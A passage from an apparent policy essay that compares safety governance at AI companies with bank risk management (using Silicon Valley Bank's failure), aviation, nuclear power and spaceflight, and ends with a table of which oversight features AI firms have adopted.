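Some evidence suggests that this arrangement helps. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid compared American banks during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Share prices fell less at banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board than at those where the officer reported to the chief executive. More cautious banks may have been more likely to have their risk officers report to the board, so the reporting line may explain only part of the difference.

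#### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had no working chief risk officer from April 2022 until around the start of 2023. During that time, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from below 0.5% to above 4%. SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise. By the end of 2022 it had about $15 billion of unrecorded losses, almost as much as its capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

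SVB bought most of the bonds while it had a chief risk officer, so the vacancy did not cause the original mistake, but it may explain why nobody corrected it. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure describes how the bank's own model showed that its interest-rate risk exceeded its limits. Managers responded by changing the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their money in the bank. It is a chief risk officer's job to object to such a change, which made the risk look smaller even though the bank still held the same bonds.

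SVB's board risk committee met 18 times in 2022, more than twice as often as in the previous year. But the review found that the directors did not get the information they needed from management and did not hold managers to account. It also criticised executive bonuses, which depended on short-term profits and ignored risk. Frequent meetings are of little use unless the committee has its own staff to tell it when a number has changed because someone adjusted the model.

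An AI company could immediately give its head of safety a second reporting line to the board. At OpenAI, Saachi Jain could report to both Sam Altman and the Safety and Security Committee, and the company could need the committee's consent to dismiss her or cut her budget. The committee should also have a deadline for filling the post permanently, since much can change during a vacancy, as it did in the eight months Silicon Valley Bank went without a chief risk officer.

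### Whether the comparison holds

Airlines count accidents per million flights, and a bank can calculate what a rise in interest rates would cost it, but nobody has an agreed figure for how safe an AI model is. That is a good reason to doubt that INPO's grades or a bank's risk limits would work in AI soon, but not to reject procedures for dissent, which are most useful when the numbers are in dispute. NASA had no agreed figure for the shuttle either. Its engineers' and managers' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of a thousand, and it would have helped to make the managers explain theirs in writing.

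AI also changes faster. Boeing spends years developing an aircraft, while OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra ready in less than a month. The NRC takes many months to resolve a differing professional opinion, and at that pace a decision about an AI model would come after the model was obsolete. But a dissent procedure can be quick. NASA heard and decided the objections to Discovery's launch at a single review, and a company could give a dissent panel a week. The pace of AI development is a stronger argument against relying on a board committee alone than against having a dissent procedure, because part-time directors are the slowest to act.

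The lack of a licensing regulator for AI is more serious. The FAA limited Boeing's production, and the NRC kept Millstone closed until its owner dealt with staff complaints. Even INPO, which is private, had more influence because its members knew the NRC might act if INPO failed. California can sue an AI company or fine it under SB 53, but a developer doesn't need anyone's permission to train a model. Safety procedures that management adopts voluntarily are likely to be weakest when they are most expensive to follow.

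Regulators sometimes see problems and do not act firmly enough. Inquiries criticised the FAA for this over the 737 MAX and the door plug, the NRC over Davis-Besse and the Federal Reserve over SVB. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can do a small part of a regulator's work at OpenAI, because the company accepted binding conditions in 2025. Anthropic, Google and Meta have not accepted similar conditions.

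AI companies also have no shared insurance pool, so one company's accident does not automatically cost the others money and might even bring them customers. They share a political risk, since a disaster at one company would probably lead to strict rules for all of them, but that risk is much vaguer than the nuclear utilities' bill of $150 million per reactor. Legislators could create a similar incentive by making every large developer pay into a fund for serious AI accidents. Until they do, an AI company has less reason than a nuclear utility to want its competitors to be safe, and a strong incentive to keep its own near misses secret.

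| Feature | Where it comes from | Whether AI companies have copied it |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for safety | Aviation | Yes, at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Directors with technical expertise | Aviation, banking | Partly. OpenAI's SSC has Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, but neither votes on the company's board |
| Confidential reporting channel | Aviation, nuclear power | Yes. SB 53 requires it of large developers and sends the reports to directors |
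| Technical authority that must approve waivers | Spaceflight | No. Safety staff advise and executives decide |
| Written dissent with a right of appeal | Spaceflight, nuclear power | Partly. OpenAI's guidelines ask for written dissents on training runs, but its reporting policy gives staff no appeal to the SSC |
| Independent panel to review a dissent | Nuclear power | Not publicly |
| Regular peer review | Nuclear power | Partly. Outside evaluators work inside OpenAI and Anthropic, under agreements those companies chose to make |
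| Head of risk who reports to the chief executive and a board committee | Banking | Not publicly |
| Regulator that can stop operations | Aviation, nuclear power, banking | No, though attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's 2025 conditions |
| Shared liability for accidents | Nuclear power | No |
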